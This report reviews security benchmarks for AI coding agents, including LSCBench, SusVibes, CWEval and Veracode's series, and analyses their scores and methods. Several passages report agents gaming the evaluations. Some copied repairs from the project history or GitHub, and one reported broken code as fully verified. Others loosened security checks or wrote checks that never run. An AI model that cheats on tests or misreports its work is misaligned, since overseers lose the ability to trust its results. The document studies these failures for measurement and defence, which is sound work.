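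The importer's missing rule is different, because almost every owner would want it. An electrician who installed wiring that could catch fire could hardly blame the customer for not asking for safe wiring. Programmers have similar professional standards, though they often fail to meet them. Horne described software written by hand as "consistently vulnerable". That record is a reason not to expect perfection from agents, but it does not make a dangerous importer acceptable.

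An agent can therefore supply the rules that almost any owner would accept and ask about the ones that depend on the owner's wishes. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, an agent that cannot ask would choose the stricter option and say so. An airline employee who cannot print the passenger list will soon complain, but one who was given access by mistake may never mention it. But people get tired of questions and work around protections that get in their way. An owner whose staff keep getting locked out may tell the agent to give everyone full access.

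OWASP holds the developer who accepts the code responsible for it, while the Cyber Resilience Act holds the manufacturer responsible. Both rules make sense for a software company, which can hire people to check the agent's work. A shop owner can be just as responsible formally but have no way to check the code. For such users, Horne's demand that companies build security into the tools is more realistic than expecting every customer to review code.

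The companies that make the models also expect them to look beyond the literal request. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards". It also suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. The Model Spec, a similar document from OpenAI, says the company's models should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. This general guidance supports the view that an agent should supply a missing security rule, but it does not specify which rules a document importer or a booking page needs. Anyone who wants to test whether agents meet the standard has to write those rules down first.

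## Benchmarks that attack what agents build

Several research groups have turned such rules into automated attacks. They give an agent an ordinary programming task, then attack the finished code with security tests the agent never sees. A benchmark is a collection of these tasks. The main score is usually the joint pass rate, the share of tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests.

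### How researchers make the tasks

Most of these benchmarks start from a vulnerability that somebody has already fixed. Comparing the code before and after the fix shows which rule the vulnerable version broke. The researchers remove that code, describe what it should do, and ask an agent to write it again.

Wu and colleagues built the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench) from 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 are public CVEs, for which the researchers favoured hard cases in large projects, with fixes that touched many files and lines. Five security experts created the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

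Each vulnerability became three tasks, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages. In the function task, the agent fills in missing functions, which average 155 lines in the original code. In the file task, it rewrites whole files, which average 1,782 lines. In the repository task, it rebuilds the entire project if that is under 8,000 lines, or a part of up to about 8,000 lines if the project is larger.

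The specification describes only what the code should do. An agent running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max drafted it from the vulnerable version without seeing the repair. A second agent, which could see the repair, removed statements that revealed the repair or that only the vulnerable version would satisfy. The five experts then reviewed every clause.

The experts also had to replace the existing tests for the public vulnerabilities. Many of those tests searched the source text for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The new security tests attack the running program and check what happens. To make sure that the tests measured the right thing, Wu and colleagues ran them on four control versions of the code:

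| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired version | Pass | Pass |
| Vulnerable original with the repair pasted in as comments | Pass | Fail |
| Code still missing | Fail | Fail |

The last control exposed eight faulty tasks. In most of them, the program could not start without the missing code, so every attack on it failed. The researchers dropped these tasks along with the vulnerabilities they came from. They also deleted anything that contained the answer, such as the project's history and compiled copies of the original.

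Alibaba's Qwen team helped create LSCBench. The team's model, Qwen3.8-Max, finished third of the six tested, so the team's role in writing the tasks gave the model no obvious advantage.

### What six agents scored

Each agent tried every task once, at its model's highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 turns and no internet access. GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex and the other five models in Claude Code.

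| Model | Code works | Works and is secure (joint pass rate) | Working code that fails the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. Let N be the number of tasks, W the number whose code works, and B the number whose code both works and is secure. Then

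joint pass rate = B / N

functionality-security gap = (W − B) / N

share of working code that is insecure = (W − B) / W

For GPT-5.6-Sol, N is 450, W is 401 and B is 111, so the joint pass rate is 24.7% and the gap is 64.4 percentage points. Of the 401 working solutions, 290 (72.3%) failed the security tests, so a user who relied on the functional tests alone would have accepted a known type of vulnerability nearly three times out of four.

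DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced far less working code than GLM-5.3, but its working code was insecure just as often. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6-Sol by two tasks out of 450, so the order at the top means little.

The 72% is also higher than the rate to expect across everything an agent writes, because every task concerns code where a person once left a flaw, and most programming is less risky. Suppose, for illustration, that one feature in twenty is as risky as these tasks and the rest are harmless. Then about 3.6% of working features would be vulnerable. But an attacker needs only one. In an application with 50 features whose flaws occur independently, the chance of at least one vulnerability would be 1 − (1 − 0.036)^50, or about 84%.

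Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on the next. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and no other model managed more than 12. Different models also succeeded on different tasks. For 198 tasks (44%), at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, but all six did so for only 19, and exactly one did so for 62. A team that ran all six would still have to recognise which solutions were secure to reach 44%.

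Larger tasks did not clearly lead to less secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% on functions to 30.7% on repositories. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the rate fell for three of the six models, although they describe it as flat or rising for every model. The largest fall was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, from 22.7% to 16.0%. Much of that fall comes from code that did not work. Among the vulnerabilities where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote working code at all three sizes, its rate rose slightly, from 24.0% to 26.7%.

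Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and reproduce the original, vulnerable design, whereas an agent writing a whole module can choose its own checks. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Which flaws agents avoid

The results differ far more between types of flaw than between models:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate, all six models |
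|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection (input that ends up running as a command or code) | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (unsafely turning stored text back into program objects) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery (a server fetches something it should refuse to fetch) | 7 | 2.4% |
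| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

With three tasks per vulnerability and six models, the 0.7% for information exposure amounts to one success in 144 attempts.

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where the defence comes from. A memory check is usually part of writing the code well. In one task, an image library follows a list of references that a malformed file can leave empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list correctly. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed malformed files while it worked, but it wrote a loop that stops when the list runs out, as careful programmers do by habit. GPT-5.6-Sol left out the check, and its program crashed on such files.

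Whether code is vulnerable to injection depends more on which of two familiar techniques the model picks. In a task that required running a system command, four models passed the parts of the command as a list, which prevents stored text from running as a new command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into a single string, which left the code vulnerable. All six versions passed the functional tests.

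At the bottom of the table, the defence is a policy about what the program should reveal or fetch. One task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to write nine lines that define settings, including a password for a signing key. Syft prints its settings in reports that users often publish. All six models gave the password the same kind of label as the neighbouring settings, so it appeared in the reports. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, found these settings in the output, and reported this as correct behaviour. The fix is a label that keeps the password out of the reports.

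It is debatable whether the models had a fair chance here. According to the specification, this group of settings appears in the reports, which is close to a request for the leak. But the word "password" is a strong hint, and the repaired version satisfies the same specification. The file-reading function described earlier, which all six models got wrong, is a harder case because nothing in it shows which directory a server may read from.

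Some unstated policies may therefore be impossible to infer from the task alone. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often a competent engineer would infer them, so the lowest scores reflect both carelessness and missing information. They also turned off the tools that let an agent ask the user questions, although the models could still have chosen the stricter option.

### How the agents went wrong

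Kimi-K3's configuration importer worked but failed every security test, which shows that an agent can be diligent without considering an attacker. The specification called for the text of each file in the archive to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" (YAML is a text format for settings) and left the choice of parser to the agent. Kimi-K3 read 11 files to learn the project's conventions and wrote the 207-line importer. When the usual build tool failed for lack of internet access, the agent found the packages it needed on the machine and compiled the code another way. The job took about 19 minutes.

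DeepSeek-V4-Pro hit the same build failure on the same task. It attributed the failure to the network, reread its own file and reported the work as "verified against all spec requirements". The code could never have run because it called a function that does not exist. Persistence therefore determined whether the importer worked, but it did not make the importer safe. Three of the five models whose code compiled, including Kimi-K3, kept the parser's unsafe default.

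The same pattern appears across the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer. (Codex counts turns differently, so GPT-5.6-Sol is not comparable.) Differences between models are weak evidence of what extra turns would do for any one of them. Comparing solutions within the same model and task size is more informative, and there secure solutions generally took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which spent markedly more turns on their secure repositories.

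Wu and colleagues conclude that when agents make code secure, they do so through choices made while writing it, not in a separate checking phase. But they only observed how agents chose to spend their turns, and did not make any agent spend extra turns looking for attacks, which might well help.

Security experts also read the records of 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model, and found that each model had its own habits:

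| Model | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reproduces the project's original code from memory, flaw included |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Also reproduces the original, and sometimes loosens a strict check to "optimise" it |
| Kimi-K3 | Does only what the specification spells out, and argues away warning signs from its own tests |
| GLM-5.3 | Allows everything when the specification is ambiguous, or writes checks that the program never calls |
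| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Omits basic defences and blames the environment instead of testing |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Writes code that hangs or becomes extremely slow |

Claude Fable 5 lost further attempts because Anthropic's safety filters rejected them. Wu and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 failures fit each description, so the table is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of their frequency. It also suggests why a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes.

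### SusVibes and the problem of remembered answers

A model that reproduces old code from memory does worse when it remembers the vulnerable version. On a benchmark built from public fixes, remembering the fixed version can inflate its score. The history of another benchmark, SusVibes, shows how large this inflation can be.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. The first version, from December 2025, had 200 tasks, and the current one has 186. In each task, the agent has to add a feature to an existing project. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the original solutions average 175 lines. The projects' developers added the security tests when they repaired the vulnerabilities. The researchers reviewed all the tests and rewrote those that would have rejected a secure solution merely for differing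 from the original.

They tested three harnesses with four models each. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, wrote the most working code. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness had the highest rate of passing both, at 12.9%. The agents scored this low even though their instructions included a general reminder about security.

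One of the flaws is easy to miss even when reading the code. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. Its function returned immediately in cases where no valid password could exist. An outsider can use such a difference in response time to learn which usernames exist, so the repaired version takes about as long in those cases as it does for a normal check. Both versions accept and reject the same passwords, so an ordinary functional test gives the same result for each.

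Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs newer agents on the 200-task version and publishes the results as a leaderboard. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) explains why some early scores were false. Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent appeared to reach a joint pass rate of 64.0%, but each project came with its full history, including the repair, and the agent had looked up the answer in 163 of 200 tasks. Without those tasks, its score was 1.5%.

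When Endor Labs hid the history, some agents downloaded the repaired files from GitHub instead. The company then banned such shortcuts in the instructions and began checking each agent's record for them. It also excluded 21 tasks whose security tests required details that nobody could guess, such as the exact wording of an error message. In one of these tasks, an agent had blocked the attack but failed because its error message was worded differently.

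Memory is harder to control. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports signs of it that include long comments copied word for word from the real repair and CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. Of 182 confirmed cases of cheating in that audit, 137 involved memory. Endor Labs counts them as failures. This is right for measuring whether an agent can work out a defence, since an agent cannot remember the repair for code that nobody has written before. However, a remembered repair protects users just as well when their project needs exactly that repair.

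The choice can change who wins. With remembered solutions included, Anthropic's Opus 5 has a joint pass rate of 46.4% and its Fable 5.1 has 41.3%, according to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. Without them, Opus 5 falls to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 leads with 37.4%. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, compares five adjusted results from the 179 remaining tasks:

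| Harness and model | Code works | Joint pass rate | Working code that fails the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70.3% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67.6% |

LSCBench also tested two of these models, and 72% of their working code failed its security tests. In this benchmark, the figures are 68% for Fable 5 and 70% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The two benchmarks come from different teams and use different tasks and mostly different languages, so their close agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one set of tests. However, both select code with a history of flaws.

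The functional tests also don't show which solutions are secure. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, so a team that wanted only the secure ones would have to check all 156. Making more tool calls didn't reliably lead to a higher score either. Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls per task, against 42 for Fable 5.1, and scored lower.

Small differences in these tables could be due to chance. When Endor Labs ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, its joint pass rate varied between 25% and 35%, and the company advises allowing for at least two to three points of uncertainty. The choice of harness can make a larger difference. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, about nine points more than in Claude Code. Frequent timeouts in Claude Code may explain part of the difference.

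### Where a person made the same mistake

None of these scores measures whether agents write less secure code than people do. Developers originally got every public case in LSCBench and SusVibes wrong, so their first attempts would score zero by design. Developers usually wrote the repaired versions only after somebody had pointed out the problem. Neither benchmark has a fair baseline, which would come from developers who receive the same specifications as the agents and no warning.

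Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison fairer in *SecureVibeBench*. They point out that SusVibes starts from the code just before the repair, which may be years after the mistake. SecureVibeBench instead starts from the project as it was when the developer introduced the flaw, and gives the agent a description of what the developer was trying to add.

Vulnerability reports rarely include when the flaw was introduced, so the researchers had to work it out. They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects and searched the projects' histories for changes that might have caused them. They then checked each suspected change by running a program that triggers the flaw. The program had to trigger it in the version after the change, but not in the version before the change or the one after the repair. Only 254 cases passed, and further quality checks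 left 105 tasks from 41 projects.

An agent's code counts as working if it behaves like the developer's version in all of the project's tests. The researchers then check for the original flaw by running the program that triggers it, and look for new flaws with a static scanner, a tool that searches code for insecure patterns without running it. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 46.7% of tasks and working code that also passed both security checks for 23.8%. About half of its working code had a confirmed or suspected flaw. Claude Code and Codex wrote as much working code or slightly more, but less of it passed the security checks.

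Chen and colleagues examined 120 pieces of code that the scanner had flagged for suspected flaws and judged half of them harmless. But only 4.9% of all solutions failed because of the scanner alone, so its false alarms cannot account for most of the insecure code.

The scanner also allowed a limited comparison with human developers. When Chen and colleagues counted only warnings that did not appear in the developer's version, the share of suspicious solutions fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. This suggests that the agents introduced more new problems than the developers did, but the scanner is noisy and the cases were selected because the developer had made a serious mistake.

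SecureVibeBench also covers only memory-related flaws, the type that agents handled best in LSCBench. Its results provide little evidence about web applications, where access rules and private data matter more.

### Applications built from scratch

Vibe coders often have no existing project and ask for a complete application. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on this kind of request. The model receives a description of a web application's backend, the part that runs on the server, and writes all of it. The benchmark has 28 such backends, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Security experts wrote the attacks by hand. The attacks send requests to the finished program as an outsider would, and can then inspect its files and database for damage.

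Scores are much higher here than in the benchmarks built from old flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working code for 81% of tasks and had a joint pass rate of 60%. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Compagna reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a joint pass rate of 56.1% on BaxBench but only 10.1% on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes. Compagna attributes this gap to SusVibes requiring changes that fit into large, messy projects. The SusVibes tasks also involve mistakes that real developers made, while some BaxBench applications may be easier to secure.

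Another part of the difference comes from how thoroughly the tests attack the code. An expert needs about three hours to prepare one BaxBench application, which limits how many attacks they can write. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) automates this work by having GPT-5 invent applications and write both the functional tests and the attacks. To check an attack, GPT-5 edits a sample program to remove or introduce the flaw, using only a description of the flaw. The attack counts as valid only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one. Each application costs less than four dollars to produce and takes a person about 15 minutes to verify.

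The researchers first ran the new tests on code that models had already written for BaxBench. The new tests found more than twice as many insecure solutions as the experts' tests had. They covered more variants of each attack and more types of flaw. False alarms do not seem to explain the difference, because a manual review of all 71 new attacks found only one unsound.

Among 2,227 working solutions, they also missed 164 that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they did not check whether the program stored passwords in plain text. A program that passes either set of tests may still be vulnerable, so every joint pass rate is an upper bound on the share of code that is both working and secure. The true share could be well below the reported one for the benchmarks built from known flaws, because their security tests mostly look for one flaw per task.

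The resulting benchmark, AutoBaxBench, has 40 new applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again did best, with working code for 83% of tasks and a joint pass rate of 36%. On the ten hardest applications, it still wrote working code for 83% of tasks, but its joint pass rate fell to 25%. GPT-5 was told to invent applications that would be easy to attack if the programmer was careless, so these figures also describe riskier software than average.

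Von Arx and colleagues found that attacks which overload a program were often unfair tests, because the specification gave no amount of traffic that the program should withstand. They left these attacks out of their main results.

Most of the BaxBench and AutoBaxBench results come from models that answer directly, without an agent loop. When von Arx and colleagues added an agent harness on the BaxBench tasks, scores improved slightly, but there was still a large gap between working and secure code.

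DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, had Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each build two complete applications feature by feature, as described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. One was a web application for tracking children's allergies and the other was a multiplayer racing game. The requests included no security advice. DryRun's scanner found at least one problem in 26 of 30 pull requests, and 143 problems in total.

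This is weaker evidence than a benchmark with hidden attacks. DryRun used its own product to determine what counted as a vulnerability, and the company benefits if agents appear to need supervision. The allergy application also had nine problems before the agents started, and Codex's finished version had eight.

The study is still useful because it followed each application as it grew and found flaws in how features connected, which a test of a single function could miss. All three agents wrote a login check for ordinary requests to the game's server, but none applied it to the separate live connection that the game uses during play. In every application, the agent also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the rest of the program.

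## Whether newer models write safer code

In one of the first security studies of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. Agents did even worse in LSCBench, but the two studies set different tasks and judged the code differently, so comparing their results cannot show a trend. Measuring a trend requires giving the same test to successive generations of models, as two academic studies and Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, have done.

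### One set of tasks for many models

Both academic studies used *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark of 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of security flaw. The model receives the beginning of a source file, with the packages it may use, a function's name and inputs, and a comment describing what the function should do. It then writes the function. The function must perform a risky operation, such as unpacking an archive, but the comment does not mention security. Each task has functional tests and a security test that runs the function on an input designed to trigger the flaw.

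Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on these tasks and concluded that models were getting "smarter, but not safer". That conclusion is harsher than their results, at least as described in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). The gap between functionality and security narrowed significantly for Claude and for GPT, where it fell from 36.0 to 14.4 percentage points. It did not change significantly for Llama.

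Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with 32 models from seven families. The Google and OpenAI families are proprietary, and the other five are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the models. The researchers followed three successive versions of each family and collected 100 answers per task from every model, for a total of 380,800 programs.

With so many answers, they could measure the gap for a single attempt and also for several. Suppose that of the n answers to task i, pᵢ work and bᵢ both work and are secure. Then

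func@k = average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − pᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

func-sec@k = average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − bᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

gap at k attempts = func@k − func-sec@k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, so each fraction is the probability that k randomly picked answers include no success. When k = 1, the expression equals the gap defined earlier, the share of answers that work but are insecure.

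The gap between how often a model writes working code and how often it writes code that is also secure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If 90 of 100 answers to a task work but only five are also secure, the gap is 85 points at one attempt. At 50 attempts it is less than three points, because 50 answers drawn at random from the 100 include at least one of the five secure ones about 97% of the time. The one-attempt gap applies to a developer who accepts whatever the model writes. The 50-attempt result shows whether the model can produce a secure answer at all, but a developer would still have to recognise that answer among the other 49.

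At one attempt, the gap for the newest flagship models ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every family narrowed its gap on at least one of the two measures, and none closed it:

| Family | Change in the gap from first to newest version, one attempt | Same, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −17.5 points | −14.8 points |
| DeepSeek | −9.4 points | −16.0 points |
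| MiniMax | −5.6 points | −8.5 points |
| Qwen | −5.0 points | Not significant |
| Z.ai | −4.6 points | −7.7 points |
| Moonshot | −3.7 points | Not significant |
| Google | Not significant | −10.7 points |

The table does not show which company is improving fastest, because OpenAI's three versions span 26 months and MiniMax's less than six. The smallest changes may be due to chance. The researchers ran 28 such comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, so one or two could have come out significant even if nothing had changed. The results for OpenAI and DeepSeek are far too strong to be explained this way.

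Progress was not steady either. GPT-5 had a gap of about 10 points in August 2025, slightly smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's almost a year later. At 50 attempts, the middle versions of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models had wider gaps than the first versions. Anyone who upgraded to one of these middle versions got a model that could not find a secure answer to some tasks that the earlier version had solved securely.

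Some of the improvement may not be real. *CWEval* is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. It is also hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of a better model, because the earliest OpenAI and Google models in the study answered directly, while their successors reason first. But DeepSeek's models all ran without reasoning, and their gap still narrowed considerably.

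### A constant gap can hide progress

With one attempt, Google's Gemini models improved more at writing secure code than any other family, but theirs was the only family in which the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were also secure did not narrow significantly. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%.

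A developer who uses only working code would still have noticed an improvement. About 45% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working answers were insecure, against about 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The gap measures insecure working code as a share of all answers, including those that fail. It can therefore stay constant, or even widen, when a model solves more tasks and its working code becomes safer.

This ambiguity explains part of the disagreement about whether models are getting safer. The share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from the first version to the newest in all seven families, but security has kept up with functionality in only some of them.

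Whether newer models write safer code does not depend much on whether they are proprietary. Cannavale and colleagues found that GPT and Claude improved while Llama did not, but Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. In the larger study, DeepSeek improved about as consistently as OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 28 points, close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6 in the earlier study.

### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

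Almost every model in every generation failed on two types of flaw, log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). Logs usually record one event per line, so if a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, the visitor can forge entries and mislead whoever later investigates an attack. Response splitting involves the same omission in the headers that a web server sends before a page. A line break there can let an attacker add headers or change the page.

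The defence in both cases is a single step, removing the line breaks. GPT-5 did this in more than half of its working answers to the response-splitting tasks, but the newest OpenAI flagship lost part of that gain. Models can clearly write the defence but seldom include it. Veracode found a similar weakness using different tasks and a different method, so the log-injection result is unlikely to be a quirk of *CWEval*.

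Other flaws became more common in newer models' code. In one task, the function has to search a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Earlier models used a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, a notation for describing text. This allows more flexible searches, but it also lets an attacker choose a pattern that keeps the program busy for a very long time.

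OpenAI's newest models sometimes write code that reads past the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did in these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro often writes code that lets numbers grow too large for the space reserved for them, which Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. DeepSeek's newest models use unsafe deserialization in nearly all their working answers to the tasks that test for it. Some types of flaw are tested by only one or two tasks, so these results cannot establish how common each flaw is in general. But they do show that a model can improve on average while getting worse at avoiding a particular flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

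Improvement also depends on the programming language. For 27 of the 32 models, working code was most often insecure in C, and in four of the seven families C improved less than any other language. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. Google's compact models nearly eliminated this flaw in Go and Python, but every working C answer from the newest of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, still had it. Go and Python provide a function that makes the text safe, while in C the model has to write one itself.

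Companies also sell smaller, cheaper versions of their models. In 13 of 22 comparisons between one of these compact models and the flagship of the same generation, the gap did not differ significantly, and in eight of the other nine the compact model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro when each had one attempt. Flash is six months newer, though, which may explain its advantage. But OpenAI's newer compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 flaw types that gave the models the most trouble.

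### Veracode's series

Veracode has published the longest-running commercial series on this question. Its first report, announced in July 2025 in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. A year later, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56%. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since 2025, to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

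Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of language (Java, JavaScript, C# or Python) and flaw (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection or weak cryptography). In each task, the model completes a function that can be written securely or insecurely. The model gets no security advice, and Veracode's own static scanner checks whether the result is secure.

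These pass rates measure only security, while a joint pass rate also requires the code to do what the request asked for. Veracode separately reports whether the code is syntactically correct, which is now true nearly 100% of the time, but a function that compiles and does nothing useful could still count as secure. The scanner can also miss flaws or flag harmless code, whereas *CWEval* runs the code and observes what happens.

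The rise from 56% to 62% does not necessarily show that any company improved its models. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. If the added models were stronger, they could have raised the average on their own.

Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. In the October 2025 round, Veracode (2025) scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 49% and GPT-5 at 70%. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol both scored 73%. Anthropic's Opus line gained 24 points, while OpenAI's main line dipped to 68% with GPT-5.5 and gained only three points overall. At least some of the rise in the average is a real improvement, but much of it may come from other companies reaching the level OpenAI was already at in 2025.

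The record is a smaller improvement than announced. The announcement compares 73% with a "previous high of 68%", but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in October 2025, a difference of less than one task out of 80. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) even cites the 72% score as evidence that the best models had got worse.

Vonk also noticed that the breakdown by type of flaw does not add up to the headline figure. Similar discrepancies appear in the spring round and in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026):

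| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Plain average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Headline figure | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Vonk suggests that the types may have different weights or numbers of tasks. But each type has 20 tasks in the design Veracode described in spring, so their plain average should match the overall rate. If the October round kept that design, the table and the headline cannot describe the same results. Even if the 18 models had passed every cryptography and SQL injection task, they would have needed to pass about 24% of the other tasks to average 62%, and the table implies they passed about 15%.

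A plausible explanation is that the headline covers only the newest models, while the breakdown averages over all the models Veracode has ever tested, now more than 100. That would also explain why the headline rose by six points while the breakdown hardly moved. If so, the table is weak evidence about the newest models and doesn't show that they have made no progress on log injection. A model that scores 73% on 80 equally weighted tasks must have passed at least 18 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode would have to publish each model's results by vulnerability type to show whether this explanation is right.

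Veracode also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with the company's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. The July announcement ends by recommending Veracode's products. This interest is a reason to be careful with the company's claims that security has stalled. Its report of a gain is somewhat more credible, since it benefits less from that result.

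### Why single functions look safer than whole projects

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on *CWEval* than on the benchmarks that test whole agents. The share of its functions that worked was 13 points higher than the share that both worked and were secure, so if at least 80% worked, between 13% and 16% of the working ones were insecure. In LSCBench, 72% of the same model's working code failed the security tests. This difference must come mainly from the tests, because working as an agent did not make the model five times as likely to write insecure code.

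One obvious cause is the choice of tasks. LSCBench favours hard cases, whereas *CWEval* consists of short exercises whose secure and insecure versions may differ by a single step. Veracode tests for four types of flaw, two of which models usually avoid. None of the four concerns access rules or the disclosure of private data, where agents did especially badly in LSCBench.

A single-function task also gives the model nearly all the relevant information, and the description points directly to the risky operation. In a real project, the relevant rule may be elsewhere or not written down at all. Server-side request forgery shows how much this can matter. Every model family became better at preventing it on *CWEval*, yet agents almost never prevented it in LSCBench's few tasks of this type. A model may well know the standard defence but not which addresses a particular server should refuse.

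Finally, some security tests are stricter than others. CWEval runs each function against an input that triggers one specific flaw. LSCBench often attacks the code in several ways and counts it as secure only if it withstands every attack. AutoBaxBuilder showed that extra attacks tend to expose more flaws.

The LSCBench and BaxBench results suggest that neither code length nor the agent loop explains much of the difference. Single-function tests are therefore useful for comparing generations of models under constant conditions, but their absolute scores overstate how securely agents write code in large projects.

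### Whether capability will close the gap

The evidence partly supports the expectation that better models write safer code. All seven model families in the October study now write more code that is both working and secure than they did at first. Reasoning also appears to help, perhaps because it gives the model a chance to notice an insecure line before it answers. In Veracode's October 2025 round, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%.

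In spring 2026, Veracode gave several reasons for thinking that the security of AI-written code had stopped improving. Models learn from public code that is full of old mistakes, and AI companies train them mainly to produce code that works. Veracode also argued that current models cannot reliably trace a user's input through a program to the place where it could do damage.

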